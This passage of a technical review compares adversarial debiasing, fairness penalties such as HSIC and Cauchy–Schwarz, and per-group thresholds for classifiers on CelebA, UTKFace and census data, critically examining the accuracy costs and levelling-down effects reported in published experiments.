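The gap in false-positive rates between men and women shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in false-negative rates from 8.2 to 1.1. Neither remaining gap is statistically significant. The gaps shrank partly because the classifier made new mistakes. It wrongly predicted a high income for 313 women, up from 120, and missed 1,416 high-earning men, up from 1,194. The number of high-earning women it missed barely changed, from 265 to 263.

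Supporters of adversarial debiasing can fairly describe this accuracy loss as small, but it came from targeting equalised odds. In Zhang and colleagues' counts, the demographic-parity gap fell only from 17.2 points to 10.0. To reach demographic parity, an adversary that did not see the true label would have had to remove the remaining 10 points too.

Han and colleagues' ADV aims at demographic parity. They compared it with REG and the plain network on four tabular datasets, all about income or employment in the United States, and averaged ten runs of each. They report eight cases, with ADV ahead on ABPC in six and on ABCC in all eight. But their results table has only seven settings, and ADV has the lowest ABPC in five. Six of the seven appear below, in percentages.

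| Dataset, attribute | Accuracy: MLP | Accuracy: REG | Accuracy: ADV | ABPC: REG | ABPC: ADV | ABCC: REG | ABCC: ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 85.54 | 85.31 | 80.03 | 62.21 | 21.26 | 10.79 | 2.60 |
| KDD Census, race | 94.94 | 94.81 | 93.72 | 10.19 | 11.11 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| KDD Census, gender | 94.84 | 94.45 | 93.66 | 8.57 | 5.11 | 1.04 | 0.45 |
| ACS-Income, race | 81.80 | 81.15 | 77.72 | 9.19 | 2.78 | 2.48 | 0.38 |
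| ACS-Income, gender | 81.78 | 80.93 | 78.42 | 3.69 | 2.54 | 1.60 | 0.48 |
| ACS-Employment, gender | 81.78 | 81.57 | 77.71 | 22.40 | 3.67 | 3.30 | 0.97 |

ADV has the lower ABCC and the lower accuracy in every row. It reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 5.5 points, while REG never reduced it by as much as one point.

The ACS-Employment results support the theory most clearly. REG was slightly fairer than ADV by the usual measures, with a ΔDP_b of 1.02 against 1.15 and a ΔDP_c of 0.39 against 0.82. But its ABCC was more than three times ADV's and its ABPC was six times ADV's, because the groups' distributions still differed even though REG had matched their averages.

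ADV's results are much weaker in the remaining setting, Adult with gender. ADV cut ΔDP_b from 21.84 to 0.31, but accuracy fell from 85.52% to 76.34%. In Zhang and colleagues' test set for Adult, 76.4% of people earn $50,000 or less, so a classifier that always predicted a low income would be about as accurate and have no gap. ADV seems to have reached parity largely by predicting a low income for nearly everyone. Its ABPC was also higher than REG's, at 87.92, and the standard deviation of 43 suggests that training was unstable.

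Han and colleagues also varied λ and plotted accuracy against ABCC. REG's trade-off curve showed higher accuracy, but ADV's extended to ABCC values that REG never reached. They tested λ only from 0 to 1 for REG, compared with 10 to 180 for ADV, so a heavier penalty might have extended REG's curve.

### Recent adversaries on faces

Recent face systems usually apply the adversary to internal features through a gradient reversal layer. *FairViT-GAN* (2025) does this in a network that predicts facial beauty, a task close to CelebA's "Attractive". *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026) uses the same mechanism in face recognition to suppress several groups of facial attributes, whereas earlier systems had mostly suppressed age. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025), the adversary predicts age band and race together, and the loss also penalizes the gap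 in true-positive rates. Han and colleagues' CelebA experiment tested a different design, in which the adversary received only the score.

In *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025) ran a direct test on both face datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They started from a large pre-trained image network and trained small add-on modules for each task. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

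| Task | Accuracy: plain | Accuracy: ADV | ΔDP_b: plain | ΔDP_b: ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, over 40 | 89.7 | 87.2 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| CelebA, "Smiling" | 93.0 | 90.1 | 14.6 | 11.6 |
| CelebA, "Wearing Hat" | 98.5 | 97.2 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| CelebA, "Bald" | 98.3 | 95.0 | 8.6 | 12.8 |

These are weak results for an adversary. It lowered accuracy on all four tasks, narrowed the demographic-parity gap on two and widened it on one. Kamalaruban and colleagues prefer another method, which trains the task module to be unrelated to a module that predicts gender. That method slightly raised accuracy on every task and reduced several other disparities, especially on "Bald", but it changed no demographic-parity gap by more than 0.3 points. On "Smiling" and UTKFace, only the adversary narrowed that gap appreciably.

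The set-up also made the adversary's task harder than usual, because one party held the task labels, another held the gender labels, and the two could exchange only the add-on modules. An adversary with direct access to both sets of labels might have done better.

### Is the price too high?

The obvious objection to ADV is that it loses too much accuracy. In Han and colleagues' results, it lost more than REG in all seven tabular settings and on both CelebA attributes, and they say that it sacrifices too much performance in pursuit of fairness.

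Supporters of adversarial debiasing can reply that REG loses less accuracy because it removes less of the dependence between scores and group. On CelebA, for example, it left a 30-point gender gap. A fair comparison would measure the accuracy each method loses at the same level of dependence, and REG often did not reach ADV's level. The remaining dependence can also matter in practice. Han and colleagues give the example of a college that changes its admission threshold each year with the number of places. If scores were independent of group, the groups' admission rates would stay equal as the threshold moved, but they might not if only the groups' average scores matched.

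Sometimes a less accurate classifier gives a better final result. Louppe and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out a rare kind of particle event while ignoring pileup, the debris of other simultaneous collisions. With λ set to 10, the classifier was less accurate, but the final result had greater statistical significance because the scores depended less on pileup.

The loss of accuracy may also be smaller than Han and colleagues' figures suggest. In *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026) combined an adversary on internal features with a penalty on the difference in mean scores. On the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, they reached 83.19% accuracy with a parity gap of 1.6 points. That is nearly seven points more accurate than Han and colleagues' ADV. The figures are averages of the five most accurate runs that met their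 fairness and privacy limits, or came closest, so they reflect what careful tuning can achieve more than what a typical run will produce.

Ekanayake and colleagues then trained a separate model to guess each person's sex from the scores, and it was right 67.2% of the time. They compare this with 50% for random guessing. But about two thirds of the people in Adult are men, so if the test set kept that mix, always guessing "man" would do about as well, and the scores would reveal very little about sex. If the test set had equal numbers of women and men, the scores still clearly contained information about sex, even though the parity gap was small.

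The reply is strongest against a penalty on mean scores, the only penalty that Han and colleagues tested. It does not show that an adversary is needed to remove the remaining dependence. Edwards and Storkey mentioned a penalty that compares whole distributions, and said it was unclear when an adversary would be preferable. Han and colleagues note that a network could also be trained directly on ABCC or ABPC, but leave that for future work.

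## The case for a fairness penalty

Han and colleagues tested a mean-score penalty, which is the simplest kind. Other penalties compare whole distributions, as an adversary does. Supporters also consider penalties practical because a penalty is one differentiable term with one weight, it avoids training two networks against each other, and developers can choose it to match the fairness condition they want.

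### One term, one weight

Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2024), in *FAIRRET*, write the general form as

loss = task loss + λ × R

where R is any differentiable measure of unfairness. A developer adds R inside an existing training step, and the software that computes gradients for the task loss computes them for R as well. There is no second network to design and no schedule of alternating updates. If R is zero only for fair classifiers, then as λ grows without limit, training becomes a search for the best classifier among the fair ones.

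R can be chosen to match the fairness condition. For demographic parity, it compares the groups' mean scores, and for equal opportunity, it compares their mean scores only on faces whose true label is positive. Buyl and colleagues list eight conditions that fit their scheme, but they found some, such as equal precision across groups, much harder to enforce than others.

The choice of penalty matters. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, each penalty tested on ACS-Income reduced the gap it targeted, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

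| Penalty | Demographic-parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.26 | 2.13 |
| Demographic parity | 0.96 | 5.37 |
| Equal opportunity | 6.32 | 0.52 |

### The same push for every face

In symbols, Han and colleagues' REG penalty is

R = | m_A − m_B |, where m_A = (1/N_A) Σ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score of face i, and N_A is the number of faces in group A. Raising one face's score by a small amount raises its group's mean by that amount divided by N_A. If group A has the higher mean, the gradient is therefore

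∂R/∂sᵢ = 1/N_A for every face in A, and −1/N_B for every face in B

Neither expression contains the face's own score, so training pushes every score in A down with strength λ/N_A and every score in B up with strength λ/N_B until the two means agree. Among the eight invented faces, the one at 0.9 and the one at 0.3 get the same push of λ/4. The sigmoid makes middling scores easier to move than extreme ones, but that effect doesn't depend on how the two groups' distributions compare.

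Buyl and colleagues plotted these gradients for a network trained on income data and concluded that such penalties only push scores up or down uniformly within each group. They also propose a penalty based on the distance between the scores and the nearest set of fair scores. Its gradient varies from person to person, but for demographic parity it also becomes zero when the groups' mean scores are equal.

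Shrinking every score also reduces the mean-score gap without making the ranking fairer. Buyl and colleagues prevent this by dividing each group's mean by the overall mean before comparing the groups.

*Fair Mixup* (Chuang and Mroueh, 2021) solves a simplified linear case exactly. In that case, the mean-score penalty removes from the classifier only the direction along which the two groups' average features differ, so any other difference between the groups can still affect the scores. This fits REG's result for gender on CelebA, where the mean scores nearly matched but the decisions did not.

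### The Prejudice Remover

The Prejudice Remover, which dates from 2012, penalises the mutual information between prediction and group:

I(Ŷ; S) = Σ p(ŷ, s) log [ p(ŷ, s) / (p(ŷ) p(s)) ]

The sum runs over both predictions and both groups. A perfect adversary would make the classifier minimise this same quantity, but whether it is much stronger than a comparison of means depends on how developers estimate the probabilities. The estimate has to use scores rather than yes-or-no decisions, because a small change in a score usually leaves the decision unchanged and so gives training no gradient.

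Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, extend the method to several groups at once and to labels with more than two values. They estimate the probability of "group A and yes" by adding up the scores of A's faces in a batch and dividing by the batch size. They chose this over adversarial estimates because it is cheaper and avoids adversarial training. But with a yes-or-no label, the estimate depends only on the group sizes and the groups' mean scores. For the eight faces, with means of 0.65 and 0.35, it gives

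I = 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.5) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.5) ≈ 0.046

The true mutual information between decision and group at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.131. The penalty again pushes the score of every face in a group equally, although the push now weakens as the groups' mean scores approach each other. The formula is stronger than the mean-score penalty, but this version also misses differences in decisions when the mean scores are equal, because the estimate is then zero.

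### Comparing whole distributions

Kernel penalties remove the blind spot. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two scores are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

κ(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth, σ, sets how quickly it falls. If two groups have the same distribution of scores, a face in A is on average as similar to the faces in B as to those in A. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the departure from this:

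MMD² = mean κ within A + mean κ within B − 2 × mean κ between A and B

With the simpler kernel κ(x, x′) = xx′, this formula reduces to (m_A − m_B)², the square of the mean-score gap. The Gaussian kernel compares more than the means because its series expansion contains every power of the scores. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two groups have the same weighted average of each power, which for scores between 0 and 1 happens only if their score distributions are the same.

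The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) applies the same idea to scores and groups together:

HSIC = (1/N²) tr(KHLH)

K is the table of pairwise similarities between the N scores. L is the corresponding table for groups, with 1 for two faces in the same group and 0 otherwise. H subtracts the row and column averages, and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal. The result is large when faces from the same group have more similar scores than faces from different groups. With two groups, HSIC is a fixed multiple of MMD² (one eighth if the groups are equal in size), so with a Gaussian kernel it is also zero only when score and group are independent.

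The Cauchy–Schwarz (CS) penalty, introduced in December 2025, starts from the two groups' density curves, p and q:

D = −log [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² × ∫q²) ]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the fraction cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only when p and q are the same curve. The kernel estimate uses the same three averages as MMD:

D ≈ log(mean κ within A) + log(mean κ within B) − 2 log(mean κ between A and B)

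The previous section described a case in which every face in A scores 0.5, while half of B scores 0.1 and half scores 0.9. The next table shows the value of each penalty for that case and for the eight faces, with σ = 0.4 for the kernels. The scales differ between rows, so rows can be compared only on whether a value is zero.

| Penalty | Eight faces | Equal means, different spread |
|---|---|---|
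| Mean-score gap | 0.300 | 0 |
| Prejudice Remover, from mean scores | 0.046 | 0 |
| HSIC | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| CS | 0.382 | 0.434 |

In the second case, HSIC pushes B's low scores up and its high scores down, so the push depends on the individual score. The weakness that Han and colleagues found in REG therefore applies to penalties that use only means, including the mean-score penalty, but not to penalties in general.

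Kernel penalties are also closely related to adversarial debiasing. MMD is the largest difference in group averages that any function in a certain family can produce, and its formula gives that maximum directly. An adversary has to learn how to distinguish the groups, but it can adapt, whereas the developer fixes a kernel penalty's family of functions in advance by choosing the kernel and σ.

The case for CS over other distribution penalties is less clear. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* proves that, for two Gaussian distributions, CS is never larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between distributions, and presents this as a tighter bound. But a smaller value does not by itself make a better penalty, since a larger λ can compensate. A more convincing argument is that CS depends on the angle between the groups' average positions in the kernel's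 feature space, while MMD depends on the distance between them, so differences in scale alone affect CS less.

### The benchmark

Results from separate papers are hard to compare. Accuracy on the Adult dataset ranges from about 68% to 85% in five papers that Han and colleagues examined. They built *FFB* to run competing methods with the same data preparation and measures. It covers three mean-score penalties (for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds), the Prejudice Remover, HSIC, an adversary on the predictions, and Madras and colleagues' adversary on internal features. The 45,079 training runs on tabular, image and text data took 14,428 GPU hours. The tabular networks have two layers of 256 units, and the image networks are convolutional.

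Han and colleagues trained each method at many values of λ. They used 14 values from 0.2 to 4 for the mean-score penalties and the adversary on predictions. HSIC produces very small numbers, as the eight faces show, so they used 15 larger values for it, from 50 to 1,000. They then divided each result by the plain network's result to plot different datasets together.

HSIC had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness overall. It was strongest on tabular data, where it narrowed the fairness gaps with little loss of accuracy, and weaker on images in both fairness and accuracy. For most methods, raising λ reduced both ΔDP_b and ABCC, so a developer could use λ to choose how much accuracy to trade for fairness. On text data, λ had no visible effect on either measure.

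The adversary on predictions was hard to control. Its results were scattered across the plots and did not form a curve, which may be due as much to training as to the method. But Madras and colleagues' version had the steadiest fairness figures of any method during training, so the result does not rule out adversaries in general.

These results support penalties more strongly on tabular data than on faces. Han and colleagues' combined plot for images includes the mean-score penalty, the Prejudice Remover and HSIC, but neither adversary, so it can't be used to compare penalties with adversaries on faces. The range of λ may also have disadvantaged the adversary, which came much closer to parity in *Retiring ΔDP* with a far larger λ.

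### Penalties near parity on CelebA

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* tests five penalties on CelebA, using ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, to predict the label "Attractive". The table shows the results for gender, in percent, averaged over ten runs. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive face higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 50.

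| Penalty | Accuracy | AUC | ΔDP_b | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.14 | 86.58 | 51.66 | 35.67 |
| Mean-score gap | 62.42 | 66.86 | 0.46 | 4.84 |
| MMD, on internal features | 62.54 | 66.47 | 1.39 | 5.89 |
| HSIC | 63.39 | 69.33 | 2.24 | 3.83 |
| Prejudice Remover | 65.5 | 71.70 | 4.00 | 5.05 |
| CS | 65.05 | 71.42 | 0.98 | 1.53 |

The paper's definition of the parity gap does not specify whether it compares decisions or scores. It much more likely compares decisions, since the plain network's gap of 51.66 is close to the 52.39 that *FFB* reports for decisions.

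All five penalties almost closed the gap, and the mean-score penalty left the smallest one. The same kind of penalty had left a 30-point gap in *Retiring ΔDP*. The networks differ, but a heavier penalty weight is the most likely explanation. The mean-score penalty also lowered accuracy by nearly 16 points, compared with 1.3 points for REG, and the other four lowered it by 12 to 16 points. Han and colleagues' adversary had similar results, with 65.25% accuracy and a gap of 1.91. Penalties that come close to parity therefore seem to lower accuracy about as much as an adversary does.

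CS has the best combination of results, with high accuracy for this group, a gap below 1 point and by far the smallest equal-opportunity gap. But it is only 1.7 points more accurate than HSIC, and the accuracy of both varies by almost 4 points (one standard deviation) from run to run, compared with 0.5 for the plain network. Heavy penalties are evidently less stable on faces than the general case for them suggests.

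The results for age are similar. CS reached 65.33% accuracy with a parity gap of 1.28, and the mean-score penalty reached 66.78% with a gap of 2.43. The paper describes the accuracy loss from CS as small, less than 3.1% with one exception, but on CelebA the loss is about 13 points for both attributes.

The CelebA table does not include ABCC or ABPC, so it does not test the main theoretical advantage of HSIC and CS, that they should match the groups' scores at every threshold. Some other evidence supports distribution-matching penalties on faces. *Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space* (2024) applies MMD to the network's output before the sigmoid and reports better results than similar penalties on two face-attribute datasets.

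Monnier and colleagues tested their version of the Prejudice Remover on CelebA, classifying hair as blond, brown or black across four groups formed by combining gender with the label "Chubby". At the heaviest penalty weight, accuracy fell by 9.1%, and the mutual information between prediction and group fell by 96%. The second figure overstates the improvement, because mutual information shrinks roughly with the square of a small gap, so a 96% reduction corresponds to gaps about 80% smaller. The rarest group also limits the method, since each batch needs enough of its faces for a reliable estimate, and CelebA has hundreds of times as many women without the label "Chubby" as with it. Monnier and colleagues did not test adversarial debiasing.

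### The bandwidth is a second setting

HSIC and CS need a bandwidth σ to be tuned as well as the penalty weight. If σ is very large compared with the differences between scores, the Gaussian kernel becomes almost flat, and both MMD² and CS shrink to roughly (m_A − m_B)²/σ². The penalty then effectively compares only the groups' means, not their whole distributions. In the example with equal means and different spreads, raising σ from 0.4 to 10 lowers CS from 0.434 to about 0.000001.

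*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* describes setting its bandwidth by a standard rule based on the median distance between data points, but elsewhere reports using a moderate value, such as 10, in the main experiments. If 10 applies to scores between 0 and 1, the penalty compared little more than the groups' mean scores.

Its tests on Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute, add to the doubt. With σ = 10 and a fixed weight, the parity gap was 20.27 points, larger than the plain network's 16.52, although CS had a gap of 2.42 in the main results. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 24.8%, which is about the share of people in Adult who earn more than $50,000, so the network was probably predicting a high income for nearly everyone. Yet accuracy was 84.7% in a separate comparison of kernels that also used σ = 1. These figures make it hard to say how well the published settings would work on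 another dataset, though they do not undermine the formula itself.

### Penalties and adversaries side by side

The same paper compares penalties directly with an adversary on Adult. The figures are percentages for gender, with standard deviations.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-score penalty | 82.42 ± 0.39 | 86.91 ± 0.80 | 1.29 ± 0.95 |
| CS | 83.04 ± 0.51 | 90.84 ± 0.35 | 2.13 ± 0.89 |
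| ADV | 81.58 ± 1.26 | 83.08 ± 0.75 | 16.3 ± 7.5 |

On average, ADV left the gap about where the plain network had it, though the large standard deviation means some runs did much better than others. The result strongly supports penalties as a practical choice, but it is weaker evidence about what an adversary can achieve, because the search for ADV's weight stopped at 3.5. In *Retiring ΔDP*, a more heavily weighted adversary almost closed the gap on the same dataset but lost much more accuracy.

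Chuang and Mroueh compared the mean-score penalty, Zhang and colleagues' adversary, and their own penalty (fair mixup) on CelebA. They used a ResNet-18 to predict "Attractive", "Smiling" and "Wavy Hair", with gender as the sensitive attribute, and plotted average precision (AP) against the gap in mean scores as λ varied.

A network trained with the mean-score penalty can equalise the groups' mean scores on its training faces without equalising them on new ones. Fair mixup is meant to address this weakness. On the Adult dataset, the mean-score penalty gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than fair mixup on the training data, but a worse one on the test data.

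To calculate the new penalty, Chuang and Mroueh blend a face from each group, pixel by pixel, in proportions t and 1 − t. Let μ(t) be the mean score of such blends. As t goes from 0 to 1, the blends change gradually from one group's faces to the other's, and the penalty adds up every rise and fall of the mean score on the way:

R = ∫₀¹ | dμ/dt | dt

If the mean score starts at 0.5, climbs to 0.7 and returns to 0.5, the mean-score gap is zero but R is 0.4. R is never smaller than the gap, so reducing R also limits the gap. In practice, training uses one value of t per batch. A variant called manifold mixup blends the network's internal features instead of the pixels.

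On all three CelebA labels, fair mixup kept a higher average precision (AP) than the mean-score penalty or the adversary at the same gap, by what Chuang and Mroueh call a large margin. Manifold mixup did better still. On "Attractive", the mean-score penalty and the adversary had similar μ(t) curves and larger gaps than fair mixup. These results are reported only in plots, and the plotted gap is the one that the mean-score penalty trains on, which favours penalties. Even so, the mean-score penalty had no clear advantage over the adversary on "Attractive", and the improvement came from a better penalty.

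## The case that neither method repays its cost

On CelebA, the penalty-based and adversarial methods that brought women and men close to parity on the "Attractive" label lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points. Some researchers doubt that the gain in parity justifies this loss. They argue that both methods often narrow a gap by performing worse for every group, and that simpler techniques, such as a separate threshold for each group, do at least as well.

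### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone. The usual measures can miss it, as the eight invented faces show. At a threshold of 0.5, both of group A's positive faces get a yes, but only one of group B's two does. A developer can close this gap by raising A's threshold to 0.85 or by lowering B's to 0.15.

| Threshold for A | Threshold for B | True-positive rate, A | True-positive rate, B | ΔDP_b | Accuracy |
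|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.75 |

Raising A's threshold or lowering B's removes both gaps and leaves accuracy at 0.75. If A's threshold is raised, a positive face in A no longer gets a yes, and B gains nothing. If B's is lowered, the positive face that the network had missed gets a yes, but so does one negative face. The last two columns don't show this difference.

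*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces levelling down to an ambiguity in most group fairness measures, which require equal rates but do not specify how high the rates should be. Developers therefore choose the most accurate classifier that meets this requirement, and that classifier often levels down. The paper allows for exceptions, such as models too simple to treat the groups differently.

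In more extreme cases, the gap narrows while accuracy falls for every group. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 95% of group A and 85% of group B, and then decides half of all cases by coin toss. Its accuracy falls to 72.5% for A and 67.5% for B, which halves the gap from 10 percentage points to 5.

### Worse for both groups on CelebA

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, argue that image networks are especially prone to this extreme form. A deep network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly. Every group's training error is then close to zero, so a penalty on the difference between the groups' error rates has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears on new faces, where it is roughly

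gap ≈ | V_A − V_B |

Here V_A and V_B are the extra errors the network makes for each group on new photographs compared with training photographs. Developers cannot measure these extra errors on the training faces, so a method that uses only those faces cannot reliably shift errors from one group to the other. It can still make the network less accurate overall, for example by adding noise to the training, which narrows the gap as the coin tosses did.

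To test this, Zietlow and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CelebA, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and averaged the results over 13 labels, such as "Smiling", "Eyeglasses" and "Black Hair". They used a mean-score penalty for equal opportunity. The adversary and the penalty have different baselines because they ran on different code. All figures are percentages.

| | Plain | ADV | Plain | REG |
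|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, better-off group | 93.66 | 93.15 | 94.46 | 94.42 |
| Accuracy, worse-off group | 89.52 | 88.08 | 90.14 | 87.86 |
| True-positive rate, better-off group | 72.29 | 59.59 | 73.88 | 56.11 |
| True-positive rate, worse-off group | 57.09 | 40.72 | 61.34 | 52.34 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 15.20 | 18.87 | 12.54 | 3.77 |

The penalty removed 70% of the equal-opportunity gap by lowering the better-off group's true-positive rate by 18 points and the worse-off group's by 9, so the network missed more positive faces in both groups. The adversary also lowered both rates but widened the gap. Chuang and Mroueh's fair mixup, which did well in their own comparison, cut the gap from 7.97 to 3.58 points, but the worse-off group's true-positive rate fell from 72.92% to 44.27%. Zietlow and colleagues reported each method at the stage of training where accuracy for the worse-off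 group was highest, so an unlucky stopping point does not explain the losses.

They recommend judging a classifier by its accuracy on the worst-off group and collecting more data for that group. When new photographs are unavailable, they generate synthetic faces by blending similar real ones inside an image-generating network. This raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 90.14% to 90.36%, but the equal-opportunity gap grew from 12.54 to 14.28 points. The results therefore support the criticism of existing methods more strongly than they support the proposed replacement.

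The theory applies only to fairness measures that a perfect classifier satisfies, and Zietlow and colleagues say that demographic parity may behave differently. The rate of "Attractive" labels differs by about 40 percentage points between women and men, so even a network that fitted the labels perfectly would have a large parity gap for a penalty to reduce.

### Adversaries against simpler training

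Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, compared adversarial training with simpler changes to training. They first used an artificial task in which networks learned to recognise ten kinds of object. For five kinds, 95% of the training images were in colour, and for the other five, 95% were in greyscale. On a balanced test set, a plain network was right 88.5% of the time, while two adversarial versions, trained to hide whether an image was in colour, reached about 84%.

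One explanation for the accuracy lost in adversarial debiasing is that useful features also carry information about the group. In one experiment, a network was trained only on colour images, so colour could not help it distinguish the objects. A simple classifier could still use that network's features to tell colour images from greyscale ones 82% of the time. An adversary that removes this information therefore also removes some of what the network needs for its main task.

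They then trained networks on 39 CelebA attributes, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and evaluated 34 of those attributes. One alternative to the adversary was oversampling, in which rare combinations of label and gender appear more often during training. Another, which they call domain-independent training, uses separate final layers for women and men on top of shared features. It adds the two layers' scores at test time, so the person's gender isn't needed.

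| Method | Weighted AP | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.7 | 0.010 |
| Adversary | 71.9 | 0.019 |
| Domain-independent | 76.3 | −0.035 |
| Oversampling | 77.6 | −0.061 |

The weighted AP counts women and men equally among the positive faces for each attribute. Bias amplification compares the gender mix of the faces the network classifies as positive with the mix in the labels. A value above zero means the network exaggerates the imbalance. The adversary was worse than the plain network on both measures, even though Wang and colleagues tried a wide range of settings for it and kept the version with the highest weighted AP among those that had hidden some gender information. Both simpler methods improved on the plain network.

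When Wang and colleagues replaced the greyscale images with pictures from another dataset, oversampling did slightly worse than the plain network, which they attribute to overfitting on the few images it repeated. Their results show that this adversary was a poor way to reduce reliance on gender, but not how well it equalised decisions, because they did not report demographic parity. They also did not test a fairness penalty.

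More recent results are similar. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one on both face datasets. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent. The gap here is the difference in accuracy between the groups.

| Task and sensitive attribute | Accuracy: plain | Accuracy: ADV | Worst group: plain | Worst group: ADV | Gap: plain | Gap: ADV |
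|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA hair, gender | 81.28 | 79.67 | 77.60 | 75.71 | 6.32 | 6.80 |
| CelebA smiling, gender | 91.87 | 90.32 | 90.68 | 89.19 | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| UTKFace race, gender | 78.06 | 73.40 | 76.52 | 71.95 | 3.29 | 3.27 |
| UTKFace gender, race | 81.65 | 78.39 | 80.04 | 77.10 | 3.81 | 3.04 |

On all four tasks, the adversary lowered both overall accuracy and the worst group's accuracy. None of the changes in the gap was clearly larger than the variation between runs. On the hair task, for instance, the gap had a standard deviation of 1.95 points with the adversary, compared with 0.11 for the plain network.

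GroupDRO, a method that concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, had almost the same overall accuracy on hair as the adversary, 79.63%, but it raised the worst group's accuracy to 78.35% and cut the gap to 2.20 points. Tan and colleagues propose training a separate expert network for each group and using it only where it does not reduce that group's accuracy on validation data. On hair, this raised overall accuracy to 82.54% and the worst group's to 79.16%, although choosing the right expert requires each person's gender as an input.

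An adversary that hides gender is not directly trained to equalise accuracy, so the unchanged gaps are weaker evidence against it than the losses in the worst group. The same kind of adversary has also helped on eye scans for glaucoma, where it raised the worse-off gender's AUC from 80.54 to 81.77 and narrowed the gap.

Rajabi and colleagues report the largest loss, from a test of an adversary on 26 CelebA attributes. For the attributes that depend most on gender, including "Attractive" and "Young", the adversary lowered AP from 0.79 to 0.333 and the parity gap from 0.255 to 0.169. For attributes that depend little on gender, such as "Black Hair" and "Smiling", AP fell from 0.843 to 0.218. Most of these labels apply to a minority of faces, so random scores would also have a low AP, and the debiased classifier may have done little better than chance.

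This collapse probably reflects poor settings, since Wang and colleagues used the same type of adversarial loss and lost less than 3 points of AP. Rajabi and colleagues' own system, which relies on an HSIC penalty, did much better on the gender-dependent attributes, with an AP of 0.732 and a parity gap of 0.146. Their comparison is therefore evidence against the adversary but not against penalties.

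### A separate threshold for each group

Developers can also train a network without debiasing and adjust only its thresholds. They rank each group's scores on a held-out set of faces and choose a threshold for each group so that the same share of each passes. They can change that share or allow a small gap between groups by moving the thresholds, without retraining. Meeting equalised odds takes more work and sometimes requires random decisions for some people.

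Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this approach against methods that act before or during training. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because researchers often applied thresholds to a weaker starting model, and often required exact equality from thresholds while allowing other methods a remaining gap.

Cruz and Hardt take a model trained for fairness and choose the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call unprocessing, shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They then take the model with the best unprocessed accuracy and adjust its thresholds to reach each permitted gap in error rates between groups.

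In one study, researchers trained about 11,000 models, mostly on US census data with race as the sensitive attribute. In every case, setting a separate threshold for each group on the most accurate model gave trade-offs between accuracy and fairness that matched or beat those of all the other models, within the margin of error. On three of the five main census tasks, a fairness method had produced that most accurate model. Such methods can therefore improve a model's scores, but once the scores are good, group thresholds are enough to reach the best available trade-offs. Thresholds also take far less computation. One of the stronger training-time methods took about ten times as long to train as the plain model it was built on.

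These results may not hold for face images. Cruz and Hardt studied equalised odds on tabular data, and their comparison included neither an adversary nor the penalties described above. In theory, thresholds are close to optimal if the scores are close to the best possible probability estimates, and such estimates are easier to get from census tables than from photographs.

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, compared group thresholds with a penalty on the squared difference in mean scores, using eight CelebA labels and demographic parity as the goal. At every weight they tried, the penalty failed to halve the parity gap on three labels and failed to cut it by 80% on seven. Group thresholds met both targets on every label. On "Attractive", group thresholds that cut the gap by 80% gave an accuracy of 77.19%.

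If the plain network's gap was about 52 points, as in *FFB*, about 10 points remained. Giving a yes to another 10% of the men would close that gap. Men make up about 42% of CelebA's faces, so by a rough calculation this would change about 4% of all decisions and leave accuracy at 73% or more. The five penalties in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* came close to parity with an accuracy of only 62% to 66%. The networks differ, but a shortfall of at least 7 points suggests that those penalties lost more accuracy than parity required.

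Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*. They found that fine-tuning trained networks to reduce bias worked much better than three methods that adjust only the outputs. When the task was to predict "Young" on CelebA, with skin tone as the sensitive attribute, an adversarial version tended to do best among the fine-tuning methods. Its adversary estimates how biased a batch of predictions is, instead of predicting each person's group.

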